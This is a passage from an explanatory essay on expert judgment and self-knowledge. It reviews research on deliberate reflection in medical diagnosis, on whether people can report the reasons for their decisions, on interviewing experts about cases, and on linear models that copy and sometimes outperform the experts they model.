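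Staal and colleagues also tried to find out whether diagnoses are especially fast when they result from availability bias, the tendency to favor whatever comes to mind easily, such as a disease the doctor has just seen. Before the test, the residents judged whether the diagnoses attached to six other cases were correct. Two of these cases resembled test cases that had a different diagnosis. A resident who had just read about pneumonia, for example, might then diagnose it in a patient who had something else.

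The residents gave the planted diagnosis about as often whether or not they had seen the earlier case, so the planned comparison was impossible. In an exploratory analysis of the cases where the manipulation seemed to have a slight effect, errors that matched the planted diagnosis took 115 seconds, the same as correct answers, and other errors took 136 seconds. Biased errors may be fast, but only 28 residents contributed to that figure, and the difference between the two kinds of error could be chance.

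A more direct approach is to change how fast doctors work and see whether their accuracy changes. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes three such experiments. When Norman and colleagues encouraged residents to slow down, the residents took longer but were no more accurate. In a trial with emergency physicians and residents, working more slowly and without interruptions made no difference. In the third experiment, a strategy of slowing down did not help trainees or senior doctors with cases designed to mislead them.

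One likely reason extra time helps a grandmaster but not a doctor is that a chess player can use it to discover something new. They can imagine a move and the reply, and find that the move loses a piece. A doctor reading a written case already has all the facts they are going to get, and if they don't know the disease, they can't learn about it by thinking for another minute. On a hospital ward, a doctor could use the time to ask another question or order a test, so experiments with written cases may underestimate the value of slowing down.

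Some researchers suggest that doctors should slow down only when they need to, which requires doctors to recognize when that is. The residents in the 2021 experiment were not very good at this. On average, they were more confident about their correct diagnoses than their incorrect ones, but the more confident residents were hardly more accurate than the others. The residents wanted to look something up in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of the cases they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

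### Deliberate reflection

The medical researcher Silvia Mamede and her colleagues developed deliberate reflection, a procedure for doctors to follow in the extra time. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps. An example adapted from Hartigan and colleagues illustrates them. A patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes has a painful, red, warm left leg.

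1. The doctor reads the case and writes down a first diagnosis. Here it might be cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the skin.
2. They go back to the case and list the findings that support this diagnosis, such as the redness, the warmth and the diabetes.
3. They list the findings that speak against it.
4. They list any findings they would expect if the diagnosis were right but which are absent. A patient with cellulitis might have a fever or a break in the skin, for instance.
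5. They name an alternative and go through the same steps for it, then do so again for a third diagnosis. If the patient recently had surgery, has been immobile since and takes a contraceptive pill, a blood clot in a deep vein becomes a serious possibility.
6. They rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

The doctor's intuition still provides the first diagnosis. The procedure then makes the doctor look for evidence against that diagnosis and compare it with alternative diagnoses.

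Kuhn and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberate reflection made doctors more accurate, especially when cases were complex or something was likely to mislead them. It helped doctors who had recently seen a similar-looking patient with a different disease, and helped them concentrate on the medical findings when a patient was disruptive. Rosen, Kartik and Vella-Baldacchino (2025), in *From Classroom to Clinic*, describe a trial in which 79 orthopedic residents in Brazil read cases that came with a diagnosis from the referring doctor. With reflection, residents accepted 17.6% of the misleading diagnoses, down from 25.9%. When the referring doctor was right, reflection raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%. The second result matters because simply becoming more suspicious would have led residents to reject good diagnoses as well as bad ones.

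Medical students have benefited less from deliberation. In one of Mamede's experiments, conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made students less accurate. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave four cases to 186 students in their fourth or fifth year. One group wrote down their first impression. The other two used guided reflection and were told to think of either two or six alternative diagnoses. The first-impression group got 47% of the cases right, compared with 42% and 41% for the groups that reflected, but the differences were not significant.

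The students who reflected changed their diagnosis in 70 cases, from wrong to right in 30 and from right to wrong in 40. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that their second diagnoses were better than their first. The right diagnosis was among those they listed in about 70% of cases, partly because they could list several. Still, many students listed the right diagnosis and chose another, which suggests that they didn't know enough to weigh the evidence they had listed.

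Lambe and colleagues offer two other explanations. Students may already diagnose by working through the facts, so their "first impressions" may not have been very intuitive. And although the cases were difficult, none involved more than one disease, so they may not have been the kind where reflection helps most.

Reviews of the whole literature are more favorable. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (2016), a summary of a review by Lambe and others, the two strategies that consistently helped were guided reflection and cognitive forcing, in which doctors learn to switch to careful analysis in situations known to cause errors. A 2019 meta-analysis, *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, pooled the trials of reflection and found an effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52), which is conventionally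 considered between small and medium.

It is less clear how much doctors would gain from using such a procedure at work. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, point out that earlier estimates combined tools for teaching with tools for use on the job. Hartigan and colleagues add that most research on reducing diagnostic error involved students or residents, usually in a laboratory, rather than the experts whose reasoning an AI would be built to copy.

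*When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an article from October 2026, argues that a decade of evidence has undone the rationale for teaching doctors to monitor their own thinking through generic reflective exercises and training against bias. This is compatible with the results for deliberate reflection, which gives doctors a specific task, such as listing the evidence against a diagnosis of cellulitis. They only have to reread the patient's file to do this, whereas a doctor who has been taught about availability bias still has to notice it in themselves.

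### When thinking about reasons does harm

An earlier study also suggested that deliberation can backfire. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked college students to rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Students who just tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters, but those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less. Wilson and Schooler thought that people who have to give reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, then change their opinion to match.

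The famous jam experiment involved only about 50 students, and it is debatable whether disagreeing with trained tasters about jam is a mistake. It would need large direct replications before anyone relied on it. Schooler had also found that witnesses who described a robber's face were worse at picking him out of a lineup. In 2014 more than 20 laboratories repeated that experiment and confirmed the effect, though it was much stronger when the description came shortly before the lineup. This supports the idea that putting something into words can interfere with recognizing it, but describing a face is different from giving reasons for a decision. Neither experiment tested experts in their own field.

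Experts can also deliberate badly because they have trouble letting go of their first idea. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* examined what happens when a position suggests a familiar attack that isn't the best move. (*Einstellung* is the German word psychologists use for a fixed way of approaching a problem.) Most players considered the familiar move first. Both experts and novices found it harder to reject when it was second-rate than when it was a blunder. One expert who chose it admitted afterward to wrongly believing it led to checkmate. Checking a first idea works best when the idea has an obvious flaw. If the idea is just good enough, the expert may stop looking for a better one.

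### Where deliberation helps

Deliberation helps most when the expert hasn't seen anything like the situation before. Vidulich and Tsang cite the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, whose pilots had 26,000 hours of flying experience between them but failed to recognize that their approach to the runway was outside the safety limits. Researchers who studied the crash suggested that training built around typical events leaves pilots unprepared for unusual ones. To deliberate, though, the pilots would first have had to notice that something was wrong. Some researchers consider this ability to switch from routine to careful thinking a hallmark of expertise in surgery. Deliberation also requires knowledge, which is why the officers at the oil fire had to bring in consultants.

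Deliberation also helps when cues conflict. A patient's red, warm leg may suggest an infection, while their recent surgery suggests a clot. A doctor relying on intuition may settle on one diagnosis without noticing the evidence for the other. Writing down the findings for and against each diagnosis makes the conflict visible. This fits the results for deliberate reflection, which has helped most in complex cases and when someone else had suggested a misleading diagnosis.

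The clearest cases are problems with an answer that can be calculated. Suppose a rapid test for COVID-19 detects 80% of infected people and correctly clears 98% of uninfected people. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to be infected? Many people would guess something near 80%, but the answer depends on how common the infection is:

probability of infection = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

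If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, the test will detect 4 of them and wrongly flag 2% of the other 9,995, which is about 200 people. Only 4 of the 204 people who test positive, or about 2%, are infected. If 1,000 people in 10,000 are infected, there will be 800 true positives and 180 false ones, so about 82% of the people who test positive are infected.

In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Most of the physicians got the COVID-19, diabetes, malaria and prostate cancer problems wrong. Hefter and colleagues scored each answer by whether it was right and how sure the person was, so confident mistakes counted most heavily. On this measure the physicians did not do significantly better than the students, though specialists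 and senior physicians did better than residents.

People also scored higher if they did well on a short test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. This is only a correlation, and being inclined to think twice isn't enough if you don't know how to combine the numbers. A good method can partly make up for not knowing how. Many studies have found that people do better on these problems when they see counts of people rather than percentages, because counts make it much easier to see how many positive results are false.

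## Whether experts can say how they decide

A doctor who uses deliberate reflection writes a list of the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The list shows how the doctor tested the first diagnosis, but not why that diagnosis came to mind, and the doctor may not know. An AI meant to reason as the doctor does, and to report that reasoning truthfully, would need both explanations. Whether its makers can get them by asking the doctor depends on what kind of knowledge the doctor has and how they ask.

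### Hard to say or impossible to say

Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell." *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) explains that people can perform skilled activities without being able to describe what they are doing, and can distinguish similar things without being able to say how. This leaves open whether they could ever explain how they do these things.

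Some knowledge is hard, but not impossible, to put into words. A baker who can tell by touch when dough is ready may never have needed to describe how it feels. An interviewer could probably get a useful description by asking about one particular loaf, and then about one that went wrong.

Even patient questioning cannot bring out other kinds of knowledge. People judge distance partly from the way parallel lines seem to converge, but Nisbett and Wilson point out that it would be absurd to ask someone how much they had relied on this. Similarly, people can recall their mother's maiden name at once, but if you ask how they found it, they can only say that it came to them.

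Psychologists found by experiment that converging lines affect how people see depth. So a researcher can sometimes discover which cues an expert uses even if the expert can never report them. But a correct description may not convey the skill, just as nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading a physicist's explanation of how cyclists stay upright.

### What a stated reason can be

Suppose the transplant physician says, "I chose her because she had waited longest." If the physician remembers looking at the waiting times and deciding on that basis, this may be a direct report. If not, the physician may be inferring the reason from the fact that the patient had waited longest. A colleague reading the file could make the same inference, and it could well be right.

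The sentence may also be a rationalization, a reason the physician gives because it makes the choice look good. Or it may state endorsed reasoning, meaning that the physician thinks waiting time should decide such cases, whether or not it decided this one.

The physician may not know which of these they are doing, and an engineer who writes down the sentence can't tell, but the difference affects how the engineer should use it. A direct report is evidence of how the physician decided. An inference is a guess to check against other decisions. A statement of endorsed reasoning is a rule the AI might follow even if the physician has often broken it. A rationalization is mostly evidence of what the physician expects other people to accept.

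### The case against self-reports

Nisbett and Wilson claim that people mostly infer their reasons. In their best-known study supporting this claim, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

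According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their choices by using a theory about what usually causes what. They say they chose a stocking for its knit rather than its place on the table because only the knit seems a plausible reason for liking it. Their explanations are correct when the theory happens to be right.

If this is right, people should be no better at explaining their own judgments than outsiders are. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about someone applying to be a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five details between versions of the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women gave the applicant several ratings and then said how much each detail had influenced each one. Outsiders who had not read a file guessed how such details would influence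 someone. The researchers could calculate each detail's real influence by comparing ratings from women who had read different versions.

| Rating of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and real influence | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

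The readers correctly reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows that grades should count, but had almost no idea what had influenced their other ratings. In every case their reports resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

Nisbett and Wilson applied the same standard to professionals. Earlier researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to each piece of information, then compared the answers with weights calculated from their judgments. The stated and calculated weights partly agreed but differed a good deal. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the professionals were repeating rules from their training and could have given the same answers before seeing any cases. They proposed testing this by asking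 stockbrokers what weights a colleague uses. If the answer predicts a broker's own judgments as well as the broker's stated weights do, the broker has shown no special knowledge of their own mind, and an engineer who interviewed them would learn little that isn't in a textbook.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively and that their participants may have been responding to hints about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson had admitted that they picked situations where they thought people would be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The applicant study's results are also averages across many readers, which can hide individuals who knew what had swayed them. Other psychologists reanalyzed the data and found clear evidence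 that readers had some access to their own thinking.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that the stocking study tested the wrong thing because it asked about the causes of a decision, while introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately remember feeling each pair in turn and finding the last one softest, without knowing that it seemed softest because it was last. This is a good defense of introspection, but it does little to reassure someone building an AI, because a physician could honestly describe every step of a decision and still leave out a bias that influenced all of them.

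The stocking study is also a poor model of expert judgment because the pairs were identical. Any reason the shoppers gave for preferring one was bound to be wrong. An experienced nurse comparing two infants, one of whom is ill, has real differences to notice and perhaps to remember.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving reasons that couldn't be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked them why they chose it. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

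When the face they had chosen was switched for the one they had rejected, people noticed immediately in only 13% of 354 trials. Counting those who said later that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26%. People didn't notice more often when the two faces were less alike. Those who didn't notice explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and they sounded as confident, detailed and emotionally engaged as people explaining real choices. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

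Petter Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people saw the switch but were too polite or embarrassed to mention it.

The participants were holding a photograph and had been told, in effect, that they had chosen it, so it was reasonable for them to look at it for reasons. People explaining a real choice may have been remembering their reasons. Even some of the tricked participants remembered the face they had originally picked and described that one, for instance by saying that a solemn woman was smiling. The experiment shows that people can invent a reason without realizing it, and that a listener can't tell from how it sounds, but not how often this happens when nobody has tricked them.

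### Thinking aloud and explaining afterward

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered Nisbett and Wilson with a theory of when reports are accurate. They held that people can report what they are paying attention to, because it is briefly in short-term memory. If you multiply 17 by 45 in your head, you can say "315" when you get to it, then "450", then "765". If you add 3 and 4, you can only say "7", because you retrieve the answer from memory without intermediate steps. Simon also described intuition as recognition.

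When people think aloud, they say whatever is on their mind as they work. Ericsson and Simon argued that this may slow people down a little but doesn't change how they think. Asking people to explain themselves does change it, because they have to look for connections they would otherwise ignore. Asking them afterward also makes them rely on memory. If they are asked late, or about how they generally do such tasks, they will fill the gaps with whatever seems likely.

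On this view, many of the people Nisbett and Wilson discuss had no chance of answering correctly. In one experiment, researchers asked participants why they had taken more electric shock than average. The participants had never compared themselves with the average, so they had nothing to remember and had to come up with a theory. The shoppers likewise had no memory of how the stockings would have seemed in a different order.

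The two sides also disagree about a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he asked how they got the idea. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described working out the solution in more than one step did mention it. Those who didn't mention it said the idea had come all at once, as we would expect if they recognized the solution. But Nisbett and Wilson note that Maier gave some participants a useless hint before the real one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped, so even the people who mentioned the right hint may have been guessing.

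In simple tasks, what people say while they are working matches what they do very closely. In a 1963 study, people sorted cards by rules they stated aloud, and they put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Expert judgment is a harder case, and Ericsson and Simon's own theory explains why. They estimate that recognition can take as little as 50 to 100 milliseconds and say that its intermediate steps never enter short-term memory. Practice has a similar effect, because steps repeated often enough run without attention. In one experiment, people learned pairs of words they could connect through a third word from an earlier list. Most said they had used a connecting word, but people who kept practicing after they knew the list were less likely to report one. Chess grandmasters who think aloud often leave out whatever made them recognize a move.

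Beginners may therefore be able to describe more of what they do than experts can. The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote that a record of someone thinking aloud "is relatively reliable only for what it positively contains." A fire commander thinking aloud at the overpass would mention the harness, the woman's back and the ladder belt. The engineer listening would learn how the commander tested each idea, but very little about why those ideas came to mind.

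### Homes, movies and stated weights

Johansson, Hall and colleagues wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no research program was continuing its experiments. Morris and colleagues have since made the most thorough attempt to continue them, with five studies of 1,144 Americans.

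In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices, either between two rental homes or between two movies. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it. Afterward, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

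To find out how much they really had cared, the researchers looked for the weights that best predicted each person's choices. In the standard model, the value of a home is

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

where each *x* is the home's score on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight that the person gives that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen a weight of 0.20 and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.56 to them. One that scores 0.8 and 0.1 is worth 0.62, so they choose the second home.

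Many people take shortcuts instead of using the full formula. Morris and colleagues tested for three: considering only one attribute, giving the same weight to every attribute the person cares about, and noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the full formula, but only 40% of the people in these studies did. That assumption may have made participants in the older experiments seem less self-aware than they were.

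For each person, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine fitted ones. The average was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of movies. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without the people who relied on a single attribute, the averages in the three studies were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

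People were less accurate in describing how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% and 36% in the two studies of homes, and 47% in the study of movies, were right about all three shortcuts. About 17% would have been right by guessing.

The remaining two studies applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. Morris and colleagues showed each of 421 observers all of one earlier participant's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights and shortcuts. This is a tougher comparison than in the applicant study, where the outsiders saw no decisions. The observers did fairly well, but their average correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for movies, so the choosers evidently knew something about themselves that their choices alone did not reveal.

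The choosers may have known how they chose by introspection, or they may have had theories about themselves that a stranger wouldn't share, such as "I'm someone who hates small homes." Morris and colleagues think that such theories can't be the whole explanation. Observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and other characteristics, and people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no better at describing their choices. The researchers accept that neither finding is conclusive.

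They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 between stated and fitted weights, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average. The scientists' prediction for the shortcuts, however, was almost exactly right. The field seems to have drawn too strong a conclusion about weights from the stockings study.

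Individuals varied widely around these averages. Some described their choices almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted who would do well, including people's answers to a questionnaire about how much insight they think they have into themselves. An engineer who interviews five surgeons therefore can't identify the reliable ones by asking how well they understand their own decisions, and would have to compare what each surgeon says with what that surgeon does.

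A smaller study, Farber's undergraduate thesis *What You Bring to the Table* (2026), found much less self-knowledge. Farber asked 471 people to make 27 choices each between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9% correctly named the attribute that had influenced them most, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence against Morris and colleagues, because their simulations showed that they needed many choices per person to measure weights accurately. With only 27, the weights calculated from people's choices may have been wrong more often than people's own answers. Still, the good results come from only two kinds of choice, and people's stated weights were noticeably less accurate for movies than for homes.

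These lay people's choices also had little consequence, and the table told them what the attributes were, whereas an expert's hardest task is often to notice that something matters. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it isn't stated explicitly. They add that in decisions about other people, someone may not want to know about their own biases, or may know about them and not want to admit them. That would be a problem in interviews with judges or hiring managers.

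The results are most relevant to experts whose work does resemble the task, such as a transplant physician comparing patients on age, tissue match and waiting time. Many physicians could probably say roughly how much each attribute counts in their decisions, though this needs testing. The study doesn't show whether they would endorse those weights. Morris and colleagues asked participants how a person should choose between the homes or movies, but did not analyze the answers in the article.

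### The nurses who knew before the blood test

The best-known attempt to recover cues that experts could not name is the study of the neonatal nurses who sensed infections before blood tests did. The researchers had to interview the nurses about particular infants to draw out the cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and according to Kahneman and Klein, a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Beth Crandall, one of the researchers, later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and helped turn them into a training program for new nurses, which spread widely.

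The change of question probably explains the difference. The nurses had no theory with which to answer "How can you tell when an infant is getting an infection?", but they could answer a question about one infant on one night from memory. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that people will often remember such things if they were paying attention at the time. A nurse can remember that an infant looked different from the day before without having realized that this caused the alarm.

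Nisbett and Wilson suspected that stockbrokers only repeat the official reasons for their decisions. The nurses did much more than that. They described cues that no textbook contained, and knowledge of adult patients would have pointed them the wrong way. They could have learned some of the cues from each other, though, and nurses at another hospital might share the same folklore.

The study doesn't show that the cues fully explain the nurses' skill. To find that out, someone would have to give the list to people without the nurses' experience, or to a computer, and check whether they spotted infections as early and with as few false alarms. Nurses are also likely to remember the infants they were right about. A cue that seems telling in those cases may be just as common in infants who turned out to be well.

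### Interviewing experts about cases

Researchers call such methods cognitive task analysis. They use semi-structured interviews to find out which cues and considerations influence an expert's judgment. Typically the interviewer asks the expert to describe one difficult case, goes over it several times and stops wherever the expert could have acted differently. At each stop, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next and what a less experienced person might have missed. Klein and his co-workers studied the fire commanders in much the same way.

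The approach predates its name. In 1954 the psychologist John Flanagan described interviews with pilots returning from combat. The interviewers asked each pilot to recall a time they had felt vertigo and say what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on, rather than asking what causes vertigo in general.

Even in these interviews, Kahneman and Klein treat the expert's answers only as evidence of how the expert decided. The researcher still has to infer the process correctly from them.

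The method has worked in other areas of nursing. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used it to study how nurses assess infants at risk of necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. The interviews again produced knowledge missing from nursing textbooks, including experienced nurses' strategies for solving problems. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* reviews eight studies that used one such interview technique. Their subjects included how nurses anticipate aggression in patients with brain injuries and how midwives decide whether to stitch a wound after a birth.

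Surgeons have a similar difficulty when they teach. They do parts of a familiar operation without attention, so they are likely to leave out steps that a beginner needs to hear. Rosen and colleagues describe a trial in which 16 residents learned knee arthroscopy, an operation done inside the joint through small openings with the help of a camera. Some used training material based on cognitive task analysis, which divided the procedure into steps, decisions and common mistakes. Those residents scored 19.5 on a scale of surgical skill, compared with 10.6 for residents who had standard guidance, and completed much more of the task.

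The difference is large, although 16 people is a small sample. The result fits the idea that the interviews recovered steps surgeons normally leave out. But the trial measured residents' performance, not how much their teachers had omitted, and the new material may have helped only because it was better organized.

An older experiment tested more directly whether people leave out things they know. Participants learned to sort items into two groups, wrote down the rule they were using and sorted a test set. A week later, they sorted the set again using only their written rule, as did strangers who had never learned the task. The participants' second attempt agreed more closely with the strangers' sorting than with their own first attempt, so they had evidently known something they didn't write down. All the sortings still agreed well, so little was lost with a simple rule. More may be lost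 when experts describe how they assess a sick infant. Such losses are one reason engineers who tried to build expert systems from interviews found the work so difficult.

### How far the two premises hold

Premise 2, that experts cannot fully put their recognition into words, is true of the process of recognition. No method of questioning has shown people how a pattern brought an answer to mind, and if Ericsson and Simon are right, people have no memory of the process to report. The premise is much weaker for the cues experts use. Experts often can't list these unaided, but interviewers have recovered some that were new to science. Interviews probably can't recover much from the radiologists who glimpsed mammograms for half a second, since they did hardly better than chance at pointing to the tumor. Researchers have had to look for those cues in the images instead.

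Experts' ability to say how they weigh those cues falls somewhere in between. Lay people can often say how much weight they give each attribute when they know what the attributes are, but they are less reliable at describing how they combine them. There is no comparable evidence for experts responding to cues they have never named. The premise hardly applies to deliberate steps, such as imagining a harness on an injured woman, because people can usually describe these as they take them.

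Premise 3, that experts partly reconstruct their reasons afterward, holds most clearly when someone asks a general question long after the event, which is how most official records and many interviews work. It holds less clearly when the question is about one recent case. People most clearly fail to report influences that seem too silly or shameful to be reasons, like the position of a stocking on a table. A transplant surgeon who turns down an organ within three seconds may be able to say that the donor's age was the problem, and may be right that age usually counts heavily. The surgeon is much less likely to say that age counted more that night because they had slept badly the night before. In the interviews with British transplant teams, a coordinator, not a surgeon, brought up the effect of poor sleep.

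## AI that copies experts' decisions

A surgeon may be unable to say how much a bad night's sleep affected their decisions about which organs to accept, but the hospital has a record of those decisions. An engineer can build a system from that record alone. Psychologists began doing this in the 1960s, after a decade of finding that simple formulas often predicted better than experts did.

### Formulas against clinicians

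In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The outcomes they forecast ranged from academic success to violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians discussing one patient tend to forget how common the outcome is in general.

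Later research mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest they were about equal.

Statisticians make these formulas without copying anyone. They take past cases with known outcomes and work out which weights on the cues would have predicted those outcomes best. But often nobody knows the outcomes. A psychologist at a suicide prevention center, for example, estimates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide but only occasionally learns what happened.

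### A model of the judge

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) uses the example of a psychologist to introduce a different method, which builds a model of the expert by fitting a formula to the expert's judgments instead of to the outcomes. Goldberg reasoned that people get tired, bored and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. If the formula captures the psychologist's usual way of weighing the cues and leaves out the random errors, it could be more accurate than the psychologist.

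Goldberg needed cases with known answers to test this, so he used Meehl's data on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each patient seemed, using only the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Goldberg built a model of each psychologist by calculating the 11 weights that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings. He used the diagnoses only when he compared the psychologists with their models.

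| Prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Three scales added, two subtracted | 0.44 |
| Best linear formula for these patients | 0.46 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The task should have favored the psychologists, because many in the profession believed that a skilled reader of this test sees patterns across the scales that adding up scores would miss.

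The typical gain was only 0.03, however, and averaging all the psychologists' ratings worked better than modeling one psychologist. A model of the average rating did no better than the average itself, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error, as it did with the radiologists who saw mammograms for half a second. But averaging requires every expert to judge every case.

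### The lens model equation

An equation from a line of research begun by the psychologist Egon Brunswik shows when a model will beat the person it copies. Brunswik compared judgment to looking at the world through a lens made of cues. To use the equation, a researcher fits two linear formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the expert's judgments. Then

*r* = *G* · *R*e · *R*s + *C* · √(1 − *R*e²) · √(1 − *R*s²)

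where

- *r* is the expert's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- *R*e is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that predicts them. It measures how predictable the environment is from a weighted sum of the cues.
- *R*s is the correlation between the judgments and the formula that predicts them. It is below 1 if the expert is inconsistent, combines cues in a way that a weighted sum can't represent, or uses cues that aren't on the list.
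- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the expert's usual weights are as good as the best ones.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert tends to judge higher than their own formula predicts in the same cases where the outcome is higher than the other formula predicts.

The model of the judge applies the expert's weights perfectly consistently, so *R*s becomes 1 and the second half of the equation disappears. The model's accuracy is therefore *G* · *R*e.

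Suppose a physician predicts how long donor kidneys will last, with *G* = 0.9, *R*e = 0.7 and *R*s = 0.8. The model scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The physician scores 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.714 × 0.6 × *C*, or about 0.504 + 0.428 × *C*.

| *C* | Physician | Model of the physician |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

If the physician departs from the formula only because of tiredness or distraction, *C* will be close to zero and the model will outperform the physician. If the physician notices something real about a donor that isn't in the file, or recognizes a dangerous combination of ordinary findings, *C* will be higher. When *C* is about 0.29, this extra knowledge makes up for the physician's inconsistency.

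Valuable intuition that a simple model can't copy would therefore show up in *C*. Some other knowledge that experts can't put into words raises *G* instead, and the model keeps it. For example, a nurse may not know how much weight they give to an infant's color and temperature, but if they effectively add the two up, a formula can recover the weights from their decisions. Random errors also lower *C*, so an inconsistent expert can have a low *C* despite knowing something useful that the model misses.

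Among Goldberg's psychologists, *C* averaged only 0.08. Putting the averages into the equation suggests that inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, while knowledge missing from the model raised it by about 0.05. So the psychologists who believed in patterns weren't entirely wrong, but most would have done slightly better by applying their own weights mechanically.

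### How much experts add to their models

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combines five decades of lens model research, covering almost 320,000 judgments in 259 task environments (249 in the version published in 2008). Accuracy averaged 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of them, and *C* averaged 0.05. These results are the usual evidence that replacing people with models of themselves improves judgments.

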